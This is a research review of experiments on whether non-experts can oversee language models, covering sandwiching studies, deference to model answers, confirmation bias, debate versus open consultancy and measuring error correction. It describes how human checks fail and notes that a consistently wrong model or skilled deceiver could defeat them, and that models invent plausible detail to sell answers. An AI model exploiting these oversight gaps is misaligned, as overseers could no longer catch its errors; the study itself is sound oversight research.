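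Bowman and colleagues analysed only four of the five people in each group. Without the model, one excluded participant scored 84% on MMLU and the other scored 89% on QuALITY, while the remaining participants averaged 57% and 49%. Both also beat the model's best score. There was a good reason to exclude them, because a sandwiching study needs participants who know less than the model. But including them would have raised the unaided averages to about 63% and 57%, and would probably have made the gain from the model look smaller. The researchers accept that the exclusions make it harder to see cases where the model fails to help.

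The researchers could not rule out that the two high scorers cheated, but from their other dealings with the pair they thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading. If so, a person who knew more facts came close to expert level on MMLU without help, and a person who could read the text in time did the same on QuALITY. This fits the idea that the other participants mainly lacked facts, but there is only one person per task, and someone who is good at trivia may be good at reasoning too.

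### Scores

| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Vote of four people, each with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 93.5% |

The model did best on its own when the researchers had it write 20 chains of reasoning and kept the one that a model of human preferences rated highest. On MMLU, they also gave it five example questions with answers. People working with the model beat this method by about 10 points on both tasks, and beat their own unaided scores by 18 points on MMLU and 28 on QuALITY.

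The expert figures are rough. MMLU's creators guessed that a committee of experts would score 90%, and the QuALITY figure comes from people who had more time but no other advantage. The other human scores are also imprecise. Four people answered the same 100 questions, so the margin of error on 75.4% is between 4 and 8 points, depending on how often they got the same questions wrong.

### How participants questioned the model

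Conversations about MMLU questions averaged 10.9 turns and two resets. Participants came to trust the model's statements of fact and to distrust its long chains of reasoning, especially when these involved arithmetic. They found it useful to ask for definitions and specific facts before asking about the question itself. One wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Bowman and colleagues cite similar findings from earlier research, in which people working with an AI system did worse if they saw its answer before trying the problem themselves.

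Participants also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the model between questions, and looked for inconsistencies. One thought that this left the model less room for "inventing plausible context to sell the answer to me". When participants pointed out a mistake in its reasoning, the model corrected itself and continued usefully, but it also accepted corrections that were wrong.

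On QuALITY, participants mostly used the model to find information in the text. They asked it for quotations and checked them against the text. When it paraphrased, they searched the text for any distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun". They found it less reliable on interpretation, such as a story's message, where it tended to invent details.

These accounts are not entirely independent of the researchers' instructions, which had already suggested asking the model for quotations and for arguments for and against each option, and resetting it often because it tended not to contradict itself. The instructions also warned that anyone who just asked the model for the answer would get fewer than three quarters of the questions right.

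### Did the model supply facts and the person reasoning?

Bowman and colleagues chose MMLU because they expected the model to have a lot of knowledge that participants lacked but to be poor at putting it together, so that participants could contribute the reasoning. Participants' comments about trusting facts and distrusting long arguments fit this well. If this explanation is right, non-experts mainly lack facts, and an unreliable model can supply them.

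The published conversations support it less clearly. The researchers printed two randomly chosen conversations from each task. One MMLU conversation was about a deed that allowed only single-family homes on plots of at least two acres. The participant asked what a negative covenant was, then an affirmative covenant, then a covenant for quiet enjoyment. These questions fit the division of labour that the researchers expected. But the participant then asked the model which of these the restriction was, and later gave it the whole scenario with all four options. The model correctly chose the negative covenant both times. In the other conversation, about the sociologist Max Weber, the participant ended by pasting in the question with its options, and submitted the option that the model picked. The participants may have reached the same conclusions themselves, but the model had reached them too.

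On QuALITY, participants worked out more of the answer themselves. One had to judge whether American presidents' inaugural addresses gave the public more instructions over time. They asked the model for quotations about early and recent addresses, then chose the right option without showing it the choices. Another participant asked about a space captain's misfortunes one at a time. They picked the right option even though some of the model's answers were nonsense. For example, when asked whether the captain was ever mugged, it answered yes and described a space battle.

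Four conversations out of about 800 can't settle the matter, but they suggest that people may have helped by getting better reasoning out of the model rather than by supplying their own. Participants reported that the model often reached the right answer if they made it work through each step. Bowman and colleagues similarly conclude that fairly simple questioning made the model argue for the correct answer more often than it chose that answer when tested alone. A program could perhaps ask such questions just as well, in which case the human would not be adding much judgement.

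### Answering or deferring

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, proposed the less flattering explanation that people might answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest. They could then score higher than both the model alone and themselves unaided, without judging whether the model's argument was sound.

Their evidence comes from Bowman's transcripts and those of a replication with a stronger model. They counted how many messages the participant sent before answering each question.

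| | Messages before a right answer | Messages before a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 4.52 | 5.60 |
| MMLU, replication | 3.61 | 5.80 |
| QuALITY, original | 4.53 | 4.54 |
| QuALITY, replication | 4.35 | 4.59 |

On MMLU, each extra message in a conversation was associated with 7% lower odds of a right answer in the original data and 15% lower odds in the replication. For someone who would otherwise be right 75% of the time, five extra messages would correspond to a fall to about 68% in the original and 57% in the replication. On QuALITY, conversation length was not significantly related to accuracy.

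The conference version of *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) also reports that accuracy on MMLU was highest when participants sent no messages. We would expect this if people recognised the questions they could answer and didn't consult the model on them. If long questioning were the source of the gain, we might have expected higher accuracy in longer conversations.

Harder questions probably draw more messages. A careful evaluator would stop early when the model's answers made sense and keep questioning it when they did not, but would still get more of the hard questions wrong. Longer conversations would then be associated with wrong answers even if every message helped. Because all four participants answered the same questions, a better test would be to check whether those who sent more messages on a given question were more likely to get it wrong. This would not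 fully solve the problem, since a question can be hard for one person and easy for another.

The significance tests also treat roughly 400 answers as independent, although they came from four people, so the evidence is weaker than the reported p-value of 0.013 suggests. The replication is more reassuring because it found the same pattern.

Participants also wrote more than pure deference requires. Pasting in the question and accepting the reply takes one message, but they averaged more than four even when they were right. They were evidently trying to do more than defer, though this doesn't show that the effort improved their answers.

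### What deference alone would score

We can estimate how well the simple strategy would have done. Let K be the share of questions that a person can answer unaided, as estimated by the chance-corrected score. On MMLU, K is 0.43. Now suppose they answer those 43% themselves and defer on the other 57% to a model that is right 57.2% of the time. Their accuracy will be:

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The participants scored 75.4%. The same calculation for QuALITY gives K = 0.31. Deferring to the model's direct answers would give a score of 72%, and deferring to its best method would give 77%. The participants' actual score was 76.8%, at the top of that range.

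| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions known (K) | 43% | 31% |
| Predicted, deferring to the model's direct answers | 76% | 72% |
| Predicted, deferring to the model's best method | 80% | 77% |
| Observed, person and model together | 75.4% | 76.8% |

The gain depends entirely on knowing when to defer to the model. On MMLU, people and the model both scored 57.2%, so a person who deferred on randomly chosen questions would still have scored 57.2%. The extra 18 points come from people keeping their own answers when they know they are right.

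The calculation makes two strong assumptions. One is that the model's errors are independent of the person's, so that it does as well on the questions people can't answer as on those they can. This is probably too generous to the model, because questions people can't answer are often obscure enough that a model gets them wrong too. If the model was right on 70% of the questions people knew, it must have been right on only 48% of the others to average 57.2%. People who deferred to it on those others would then score 70% overall, and something else, such as careful questioning, would have to explain the remaining 5 points.

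The other assumption is that people know exactly which questions they can answer correctly. If they also held firm but false beliefs on 10% of the questions, they would keep those wrong answers instead of deferring to the model. K would then have to be 46% to produce the same unaided score, and the predicted total would fall to 71%. Unaided participants' confidence matched their accuracy fairly well on MMLU, so they had a decent sense of what they knew, but it can't have been perfect.

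Both assumptions overstate how well deference would work in practice. Partial knowledge has the opposite effect, since a person who can rule out two options will sometimes notice that the model has chosen one of them. Every figure has a margin of error of several points, so the near-perfect match on MMLU is partly luck. The calculation shows that participants could have produced the headline result merely by deferring, though it doesn't prove that they did. The result alone is therefore not good evidence that non-experts can judge a model's reasoning.

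Recchia and colleagues don't think the strategy explains the QuALITY result. They argue in the conference version that it would not have been useful there, because nobody could read the story in five minutes. This seems too strong. Unaided participants scored 48.6% in the same five minutes, well above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have found a fair number of answers themselves. The better objection is that participants might not have had time both to skim the story and to use the model. Their habit of checking quotations also explains the QuALITY result more naturally, since it gave them a real check on the model that they didn't have on MMLU.

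If deference does explain the MMLU result, the gain will shrink as models improve. A person who defers in this way scores K(1 − m) higher than the model, where m is the model's accuracy. With K at 0.43, the gain is 18 points when the model is right 57.2% of the time, but only 2 points when it is right 95% of the time. On the questions scalable oversight is meant for, which no human can answer, K is zero and the person does no better than the model.

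### Confident errors

Using the model raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80% on MMLU and from 38% to 75% on QuALITY. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but doubled from 6 to 12 on MMLU. We might expect this if people could check the model's claims on QuALITY but had to trust them on MMLU.

Voting shows a similar difference. Bowman and colleagues combined the four participants' answers, giving more weight to confident ones. On MMLU, this raised accuracy from 57% to 66% among people working alone, because different people knew different things, but added less than 3 points among people using the model. On QuALITY, it added 9 points among people using the model. Voting corrects errors only if people make different ones, so the small gain on MMLU suggests that participants using the model often made the same errors,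 perhaps because they had all believed the same model. With only 100 questions per condition, chance could also explain much of these differences.

Shared errors are dangerous because agreement looks like confirmation. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99% on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81% of those. About 16 of its 22 wrong answers on MMLU therefore had maximum confidence, as did about 11 of 14 on QuALITY. The method multiplies people's stated probabilities together, which treats four opinions as four separate pieces of evidence, even if they all rest on the same false statement by the model and should count as something closer to one.

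Bowman and colleagues describe a participant who was misled on a question about which leadership style got the most work out of the subjects in a 1939 experiment by Kurt Lewin and two colleagues. The right answer was authoritarian leadership. The participant followed good practice, first asking the model for background and then giving it options as true-or-false statements in fresh conversations. The model's replies marked the authoritarian option as false and supported democratic leadership, so the participant chose that.

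Here the participant lacked a fact, and the only available source had it wrong. Asking again in a fresh conversation can expose a model that is making up its answers, but not one that has thoroughly learned a falsehood. A web search might well have settled the question. The replies also contained a small clue, since authoritarian leaders were described as getting moderate results in one conversation and as the least effective of all in another. A very alert evaluator might have become suspicious at this contradiction, but would still not have known which answer was right.

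### A larger study with newer models

Bowman and colleagues used different questions for the two conditions, so they couldn't measure how often the model changed a given person's answer. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) could measure this in *ChatBench*, which used 396 MMLU questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. They recruited 650 online workers for their main study and paired each with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b, a much weaker model. About half of the participants answered each question alone before asking the model about it.

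In that group, people corrected 54% of their wrong answers after using the model and changed 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. These new errors need not reflect poor judgement, because some right answers are lucky guesses. A person who deferred to the model only when guessing would correct 57% of their wrong answers and lose 11% of their right ones, based on the figures from Bowman's MMLU experiment. The similarity is partly coincidence, because the two studies used different models and questions, but it means that such rates are not evidence of skilled evaluation.

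The main result differs from Bowman's. On mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone. They can't have been using the answer-or-defer strategy perfectly, because that would have put them slightly ahead of the model.

Chang and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-4o always answered correctly on its own but the person using it got the question wrong. The model had given the right answer in only about 36% of these conversations (the figure is approximate because GPT-4o itself classified them). In the others it had given a wrong answer or no clear answer, often because the person had asked a slightly different question or left out something essential. Most of these failures therefore had little to do with judging an answer, because the person never saw the right one. Deferring to a model takes some skill, since the person has to give it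 the whole problem. Bowman's participants had careful instructions and practiced on 100 questions with feedback, while Chang's had nine questions with the model and a bonus of ten cents for each right answer.

People sometimes caught the model's mistakes. Participants correctly answered some questions that the models nearly always got wrong alone. In nearly half of these cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation, so the way the person asked apparently helped. In others, the person chose the right answer although the model never gave it. This happened especially often with Llama, which made more mistakes to catch. It also narrowed the gap between the models. GPT-4o alone was 25 points more accurate than Llama alone, but people using GPT-4o were only 5 to 9 points more accurate than people using Llama.

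## Non-experts checking answers in fields they do not know

People who answer the questions they know and defer to the model on the rest do better than the model only if they know some things that it gets wrong. To test people without that advantage, Recchia and colleagues ran two experiments using two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language whose grammar is strict enough for a computer to check. Few participants would know much about any of these, let alone something the model did not. In one experiment, people chatted with a model without web access. In the other, they read a single answer from a model and then researched it online for about 20 minutes.

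### Chatting without the web

The chat experiment had 192 participants, who each answered one question from each field. The researchers chose questions so that the model, a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, got exactly 75% right when asked directly. Each participant received three questions that the model had answered correctly and one it got wrong, but knew only that the model was right most of the time. The instructions also included the techniques that Bowman's participants had found useful, such as asking about each option in a fresh conversation.

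Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% of the time after chatting with the model. The second score was still significantly below the model's 75%. Corrected for guessing, the three scores are 0.10, 0.42 and 0.50. Someone who knew 10% of the answers and deferred to the model on the rest would have scored 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75, or about 78%. That is only about 3 points better than the model, compared with 18 on Bowman's MMLU questions, and participants still fell well short of it.

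The 71% average combines two opposite effects. Participants correctly answered only 72 (38%) of the 192 questions the model got wrong, so they must have correctly answered about 82% of the other 576. Blind guessing would have produced about 96 right answers on the 192 questions, so talking to the model probably made people worse on the questions where oversight mattered most. They also missed about 100 questions that the model got right, more than the 72 they got right when the model was wrong.

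Half the participants, chosen at random, read two short arguments by the model before chatting, one for each option. Their overall accuracy was 73%, not significantly higher than the 69% for the others. But reading the arguments did make them more cautious. Chatting multiplied their odds on the model's preferred answer by about 2.9, compared with about 5 for the others. When the model's preferred answer was wrong, those who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate. The researchers had not planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. A plausible explanation is that reading a convincing case for each option shows people that the model can argue convincingly for something false.

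Because of this caution, the probabilities people gave for their final answers were less accurate, on average, in the group that saw both arguments. Confidently deferring to a model usually works when the model is right three times out of four.

### How people caught the model's errors

Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants reached the right answer although the model had originally got it wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer this time. Twelve had other explanations; for example, four participants seem to have submitted the opposite of what they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, participants had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from its replies to different questions, or both.

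Spotting a contradiction takes reasoning but hardly any knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows nothing about surgery can still see that two statements about an operation cannot both be true. These 40 conversations are good evidence that some non-experts can reason about a model's claims even when they lack the facts to check them.

They are weaker evidence that this is a reliable way to supervise a model. The 40 successes came from 192 opportunities, about 21%. A contradiction shows that the model is unreliable but not which of its statements is false. With two options, someone who distrusts the model's answer can pick the other one, but with four they would still have three to choose from. The researchers also read only conversations that ended well. Some of the roughly 100 mistakes on questions the model had answered correctly may have come from people who noticed a contradiction and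 then rejected a right answer.

The method also fails when a model is consistently wrong, as on Bowman's leadership question. Recchia and colleagues warn that a skilled deceiver would probably defeat it too. Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3.5 and may well contradict themselves less often.

If success depends on reasoning, we might expect people who reason well to do better. After the main task, participants took tests of numeracy, logic and resistance to trick questions, and tried a difficult grid puzzle. One logic question asked whether carpets must be animals if all animals have hairs and carpets have hairs. Numeracy correlated with accuracy on the main task at 0.25, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in accuracy between people. Logic correlated at 0.15, and the other two tests showed no clear relationship. In regressions that included both numeracy and logic, neither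 predicted success.

Reasoning may still have mattered, because four questions are far too few to measure a person's ability. If people's true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 10 points, luck on four questions adds a standard deviation of about 23 points, so a true correlation of 0.6 between numeracy and ability would appear as only about 0.24. Deference also hides differences in reasoning, because anyone who always chose the model's original answer would get exactly three questions right. The tests also measured general reasoning, not the kind specific to law or surgery.

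The researchers tried to reproduce the best participants' methods with GPT-3.5. They showed the model a conversation from each participant and had it imitate that person's way of questioning on 72 new questions, on which it normally scored 75%. The best imitation scored 84.9%. Since this was the best of 192 attempts, some of the gain may be luck. The participant it imitated had held unusually long conversations, which the researchers think worked by giving the model more steps in which to reconsider. If so, this participant helped mainly by improving the model's reasoning, as people may also have done in Bowman's experiment.

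### Twenty minutes of research on each answer

The web experiment gave its 106 participants much better conditions. They were freelancers in the United Kingdom who had passed a short version of the task, and each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave a probability for every option, then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4 and gave new probabilities. They then searched the web for about 20 minutes, recording their screens, and gave their final probabilities. They could not use chatbots, and the researchers had reworded the law and surgery questions so that nobody could find the originals by searching.

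GPT-4 had answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly, or 75%. Participants scored 74%, slightly lower than if they had copied GPT-4 every time. At 20 minutes a question, they did roughly 1,700 hours of research in total.

Their scores were also similar, with a standard deviation of 4 points, or about two questions. We would expect this if nearly everyone gave GPT-4's answer to nearly every question, since complete deference would give everyone exactly 75%. The average of 74% also limits how many of GPT-4's errors they could have caught. For example, if they were right on 92% of the questions GPT-4 got right, they would have been right on only 20% of those it got wrong.

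About half the participants also received research guidance, six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. They scored 73%, which was not significantly different from the score of those without the guidance. In the first of two waves of recruitment, people with the guidance did slightly worse than those without it (72% against 74%). The difference disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid a $15 bonus for most right answers and let people stop early if further searching seemed pointless.

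The guidance was probably too poor to test the idea fairly. For the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts judged only 28 of its 72 suggestions likely to point a non-expert in a useful direction. They approved 10 of 18 in surgery but only 4 of 18 in Lojban. A model that overlooks something when answering a question may well overlook it again when suggesting what to check.

### Confirmation bias

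Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than just after reading it, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for, interpret and remember information in ways that favour existing beliefs. This would be a third cause of failure, alongside missing facts and missing reasoning. An evaluator who can find the facts and reason from them might still fail because they saw the model's answer first. Confirmation bias differs from deference because the evaluator does look for independent evidence.

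The bias could affect both what evaluators look up and what they conclude. Suppose a model recommends option A and gives three reasons. An evaluator looks them up and finds that all three are true. But the model may have left out a fourth consideration that makes B correct, and checking the three reasons won't reveal it. In the first wave, people who finished early were instructed to spend the remaining time verifying claims in the AI's answer, which encouraged this kind of checking. The second wave dropped that instruction, and confidence in wrong answers still rose.

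In Recchia and colleagues' conference paper, participants also describe treating a lack of contradictory evidence as confirmation. One had researched the exceptions to the hearsay rule, which restricts second-hand evidence in court, and "saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B". Another found nothing that disputed the AI's answer and decided the AI must be correct.

Finding no contradiction is some evidence that an answer is right, and it is stronger evidence when the search was better. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right. If 20 minutes of research would expose a wrong answer 80% of the time, finding nothing should raise that chance to about 94%. If it would expose a wrong answer only 20% of the time, the chance should rise to just 79%. Non-experts in law or surgery are poorly placed to judge which rate is closer to their own, and may easily overestimate how thorough their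 research was.

A person who weighs evidence properly will sometimes become more confident in a wrong answer, but over many wrong answers their confidence should fall on average. The average rise therefore suggests that something went wrong, though not necessarily confirmation bias. Everyone saw the same 12 wrong answers, and GPT-4 may have got these questions wrong because the online material about them is misleading. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023), in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity*, found that searching for information about false news stories could raise belief in them by about 20%, with the effect concentrated among people whose search engines returned lower-quality information. To separate the two explanations, researchers could randomly assign some people to do their research before they see the model's answer.

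An experiment at Google DeepMind comes closer to isolating the effect of the answer itself. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), people checked the accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models, with help from an AI fact-checker. Different groups saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. The researchers focused on 280 sentences for which the fact-checker had low confidence and was right only 60.5% of the time.

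| What people saw | Accuracy when the fact-checker was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus its reasoning and verdict | 86% | significantly below 61.5% |

Showing people only the evidence helped when the fact-checker was right and did no harm when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when they were right but misled people when they were wrong. These people had the same evidence, so a lack of facts can't explain why they were misled. A wrong verdict shown alone did not significantly lower accuracy, so the harm seems to come from combining a verdict with reasons or a statement of confidence.

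Some of this may be deference, because people who trust a verdict may not read the evidence. Checking a sentence against quotations also takes less specialist knowledge than checking an answer about surgery. But the experiment shows that seeing a model's conclusion can cause errors that seeing only its evidence does not. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with people who had more practice, the evidence no longer helped, and showing the full output with a confidence rating reduced overall accuracy on these sentences.

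### Ten people with the web and no model

Recchia and colleagues also recruited ten people to answer the same 48 questions using only web searches. The recruits averaged 73%, about the same as the people who had GPT-4's answers. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main groups, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than almost all of those participants.

These results are evidence against the claim that web access barely helps non-experts. Before searching or seeing GPT-4's answers, the main participants gave the right option an average probability of about 53%, barely better than guessing. If the ten started at a similar level, web access added about 20 percentage points. Their chance-corrected score was 0.46, compared with 0.12 for GPQA's non-experts, who also had web access and spent longer on each question.

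The question types probably explain much of the difference. GPQA's question writers tried to write questions that people could not answer by searching the web. Recchia and colleagues only made sure that nobody could find the original question online, so a textbook or legal guide could still explain the principle it tested. Comparing two options is also easier than choosing among four, because the difference between them often shows what to look up. Web search therefore seems to help a good deal with difficult professional questions that were not chosen for being hard to search. The novices who scored about 5% on biology questions with web access faced harder material and had to judge every statement in a question correctly.

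Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the 95% interval for their average runs from about 64% to 82%. The researchers did not assign them to this condition at random, so they may have differed from the other participants. Some may also not have been complete beginners. Of the 116 people in the experiment, 16 reported professional experience in medicine and 10 in law, although such experience did not significantly predict success in the main groups.

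The two high scores are still hard to explain as luck. Someone with a true accuracy of 73% would get 42 or more of 48 questions right only about 1% or 2% of the time. If one in twenty of the 106 main participants could have done as well, we would expect about five such scores, but there were none. Perhaps GPT-4's answers pulled the main participants' scores towards 75%, helping weak researchers and holding back strong ones. This would fit the spread of scores, which had a standard deviation of 12 points among the ten and 4 to 6 in the main groups. An experiment with random assignment and a larger web-only group could test this explanation.

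The researchers also trained a newer model, GPT-4o, on 72 records of how the two top scorers had searched, but it did no better than when they simply asked it the questions.

### What a Lojban question requires

One question from the web experiment asks for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differ only in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 translated these as "cry" and "scream" and chose *klaku*.

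An evaluator cannot deduce the meaning of *klaku* and needs a dictionary, but one was easy to find. In a screen recording, a participant searched for *klaku* and *krixa* together and soon reached the entry for *krixa* in an online dictionary.

The entry defines *krixa* as crying out, yelling or howling, which does not settle the question by itself. "Cry" can mean to weep or to shout, and the evaluator has to infer from the funeral that it means weeping here. Someone who looked up only *krixa* and saw "cries out" might choose the wrong option even with the relevant definition on the screen.

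Evaluators also need inference to decide which facts to look for. Comparing the options shows that only one word matters, so the evaluator can ignore the grammar of the rest. Two of GPT-4's six suggestions were to look up the two words, but two others concerned phrases that appear in both options and so could not help the evaluator choose between them. A participant who followed all six might have spent much of the 20 minutes learning irrelevant grammar.

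Each Lojban question in the chat experiment paired a grammatical sentence with a scrambled version of it, and participants had to say which was grammatical. They needed to know the language's rules and apply them to the whole sentence, so a dictionary would not have been enough. The researchers checked the answers with a computer program, and a participant with web access who found it would not have needed to know the rules or apply them.

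### Open consultancy as a baseline

The main groups in the web experiment faced a form of open consultancy, in which the model picks the answer it favours and argues for it to the evaluator. Most earlier experiments used ordinary consultancy, where researchers assign the model an answer to argue for, and half the time it is the wrong one. A judge who always believes the model then scores 50%. Under open consultancy, the same judge scores as well as the model, so that strategy is much harder to beat. Open consultancy is also more realistic. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the overseer of a working system is often a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

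The term comes from *Open consultancy*, a 2024 post by Fabien Roger. In Roger's version, developers also train the model to make its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. Recchia and colleagues left out this training, and their research guidance still did not improve on the result.

The 2024 paper *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* compared open consultancy with open debate, in which one model chooses an answer and another argues against it. The judges were mostly weaker models, such as GPT-3.5. Under open consultancy, they did well when the consultant was right and badly when it was wrong. Under open debate, they did much better when the chosen answer was wrong but slightly worse when it was right.

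On the text questions without a hidden article, the stronger model chose the right answer 84% of the time, so a 2-point loss in judges' accuracy when the model is right cancels a 10-point gain when it is wrong. This helps explain why open debate had no consistent advantage in overall accuracy, even though it exposed more errors. In Recchia's chat experiment, two-sided arguments similarly helped human judges when the model was wrong, and did not clearly hurt them when it was right.

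Several other experiments have used human judges, but the researchers assigned the side that the consultant argued. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), people judged answers to questions about a story from the evidence that debaters or a consultant reported. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges assessed claims about COVID-19. Carro and colleagues asked judges about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments.

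| Experiment with human judges | Accuracy after debate | Accuracy after assigned consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, human debaters | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, AI debaters | 78% | 80% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, judges with mainstream beliefs | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, sceptical judges | 69.0% | 64.3% |
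| Carro and colleagues | 57.6% | 48.8% |

Debate did better in four of the five comparisons, though the difference for sceptical judges was not significant. The exception may be due to the AI consultants of 2023, which were much worse than people at arguing for a wrong answer. With human consultants, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant had obscured the relevant evidence. These judges lacked facts, and better reasoning could only partly have made up for that.

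The COVID-19 result shows that a single advocate can make judges less accurate. Accuracy among judges with mainstream beliefs fell from 63.4% to 55.9% after consultancy, while debate raised a similar group's accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%. In Carro's experiment, the gain from debate was significant, but the judges started at only 41.3% because many of them held false beliefs. If the debate merely made them unsure, their accuracy would have risen towards 50% without their learning which side was right. The final 57.6% fits 53 right answers from 92 people, only 7 more than expected from guessing.

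None of these results shows that people judging a debate would do better than people who followed a model's preferred answer. Following a model that is right 90% of the time would beat every debate score in the table. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) uses a fairer comparison, with a consultant that does not have to argue for false answers, but its judges are AI models.

Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a leading model as the consultant. The fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues is a partial exception. People who saw only the evidence were significantly more accurate than people who saw the fact-checker's verdict and confidence rating. They were also more accurate than people who saw two opposing cases. The opposing cases, which were much like a one-round debate,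 neither helped nor misled people. But the fact-checker was right on only 60.5% of these sentences, so following its verdict worked much less well than it would with a model that is usually right.

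## Oversight when models outscore the experts

A sandwiching study needs experts who are better than the model, because someone has to judge whether the non-experts supervised it well. Suppose a model is right 96% of the time and an expert 81%, and their mistakes are independent. When exactly one of them is right, it is the model about 85% of the time. Researchers who trust the expert will therefore usually be mistaken when they mark non-experts wrong for accepting a model's answer that the expert rejects.

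Artificial Analysis lists a top score of 96.3% on GPQA Diamond, by GPT-6 Astra. Experts scored 81.3% when they validated the questions, and a new group of experts that OpenAI later recruited scored 69.7%. In May 2026, Epoch AI called the benchmark "clearly saturated". Such tests usually consist of text questions that are easy to mark and that experts can answer within hours, and Epoch AI called this approach obsolete.

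Models also do well on unpublished research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 calculations in theoretical physics that would typically take a leading specialist about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with web access and computing tools, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3. The researchers doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. They did not test human physicists, though, so the comparison with people rests on their estimates of the time needed.

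Whether models outscore experts is less clear on Humanity's Last Exam. The best model scored 8.3% when the exam came out in early 2025 and 48.4% by February 2026, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, which would still have left them well ahead.

The 90% is hard to believe, at least for physics. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, 2026) had physicists audit the exam's text-only physics questions and discarded 86 of 202 because the question or its listed answer was defective. A physicist who solved every sound problem would still lose marks on many of the 86, so scoring 90% would require matching many bad answers in the answer key.

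### Why average accuracy stops measuring oversight

Blind trust in a mostly truthful model can outscore careful checking, as Sudhir and colleagues argued, and the problem grows as models improve. Suppose a model correctly answers 950 of 1,000 questions. An evaluator who accepts every answer scores 950. A second evaluator who checks the answers, corrects 30 of the 50 wrong ones, and mistakenly replaces 50 right ones scores 930.

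| | Accepts everything | Checks the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 950 of 950 | 900 of 950 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 0 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Average accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Accuracy where the model is wrong | 0% | 60% |

The first evaluator has the higher average, but the second is more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. Accuracy on those questions can't be the only measure, because when each question has two options, someone who rejected every model answer would score 100% on them and 0% on the rest. Researchers therefore also need to report how often people keep the model's correct answers.

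Let m be the model's accuracy, s the share of its right answers that an evaluator keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the evaluator corrects. The evaluator's accuracy is ms + (1 − m)c, which is higher than the model's only if:

c / (1 − s) > m / (1 − m)

When the model is right 75% of the time, the right-hand side is 3, so to outscore it people must correct wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they spoil right ones. The threshold rises to 19 for a model that is right 95% of the time, and to 26 at GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. The second evaluator in the table has a ratio of about 11. With a model that was right 75% of the time, the same rates would have produced a score of 86%, 11 points better than deferring. In Recchia's chat experiment, participants scored below the model because their ratio was only 2: they corrected 38% of its errors and got about 18% of its right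 answers wrong.

Evidence that people often fall short of this standard predates today's models. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two did better alone. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* adds 35,613 judgements by 416 people on eight sets of safety-related tasks. With the kinds of AI assistance tested, people corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their average accuracy rose. Oversight would have seemed to improve in those cases if judged by average accuracy alone.

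The same researchers also combined human and AI judgements after the fact, but on average this added little to the better of the two. Jain and colleagues used the AI's confidence to decide how to combine its ratings with people's, and the combination was more accurate than either alone. This approach makes sense if the AI makes most of its errors when its confidence is low, because people then have more influence where they can be useful. It would not help with confident errors, such as the one about leadership styles in Bowman's experiment.

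### How many questions it takes

Measuring how often evaluators correct a model's errors requires a large sample of them. If evaluators correct about half, researchers need about 96 independent errors for a margin of error of 10 percentage points. That takes about 380 questions if the model is right 75% of the time, about 1,900 at 95%, and about 2,600 at 96.3%. GPQA's non-experts took 37 minutes per question, so 1,900 questions would take nearly 1,200 hours, even with only one person per question.

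Diamond has 198 questions, and the best model misses about seven. If evaluators corrected four of the seven, the 95% interval for their true correction rate would run from about 18% to 90%. Asking more people the same seven questions would show how people do on those questions, but would provide little evidence about other errors the model might make.

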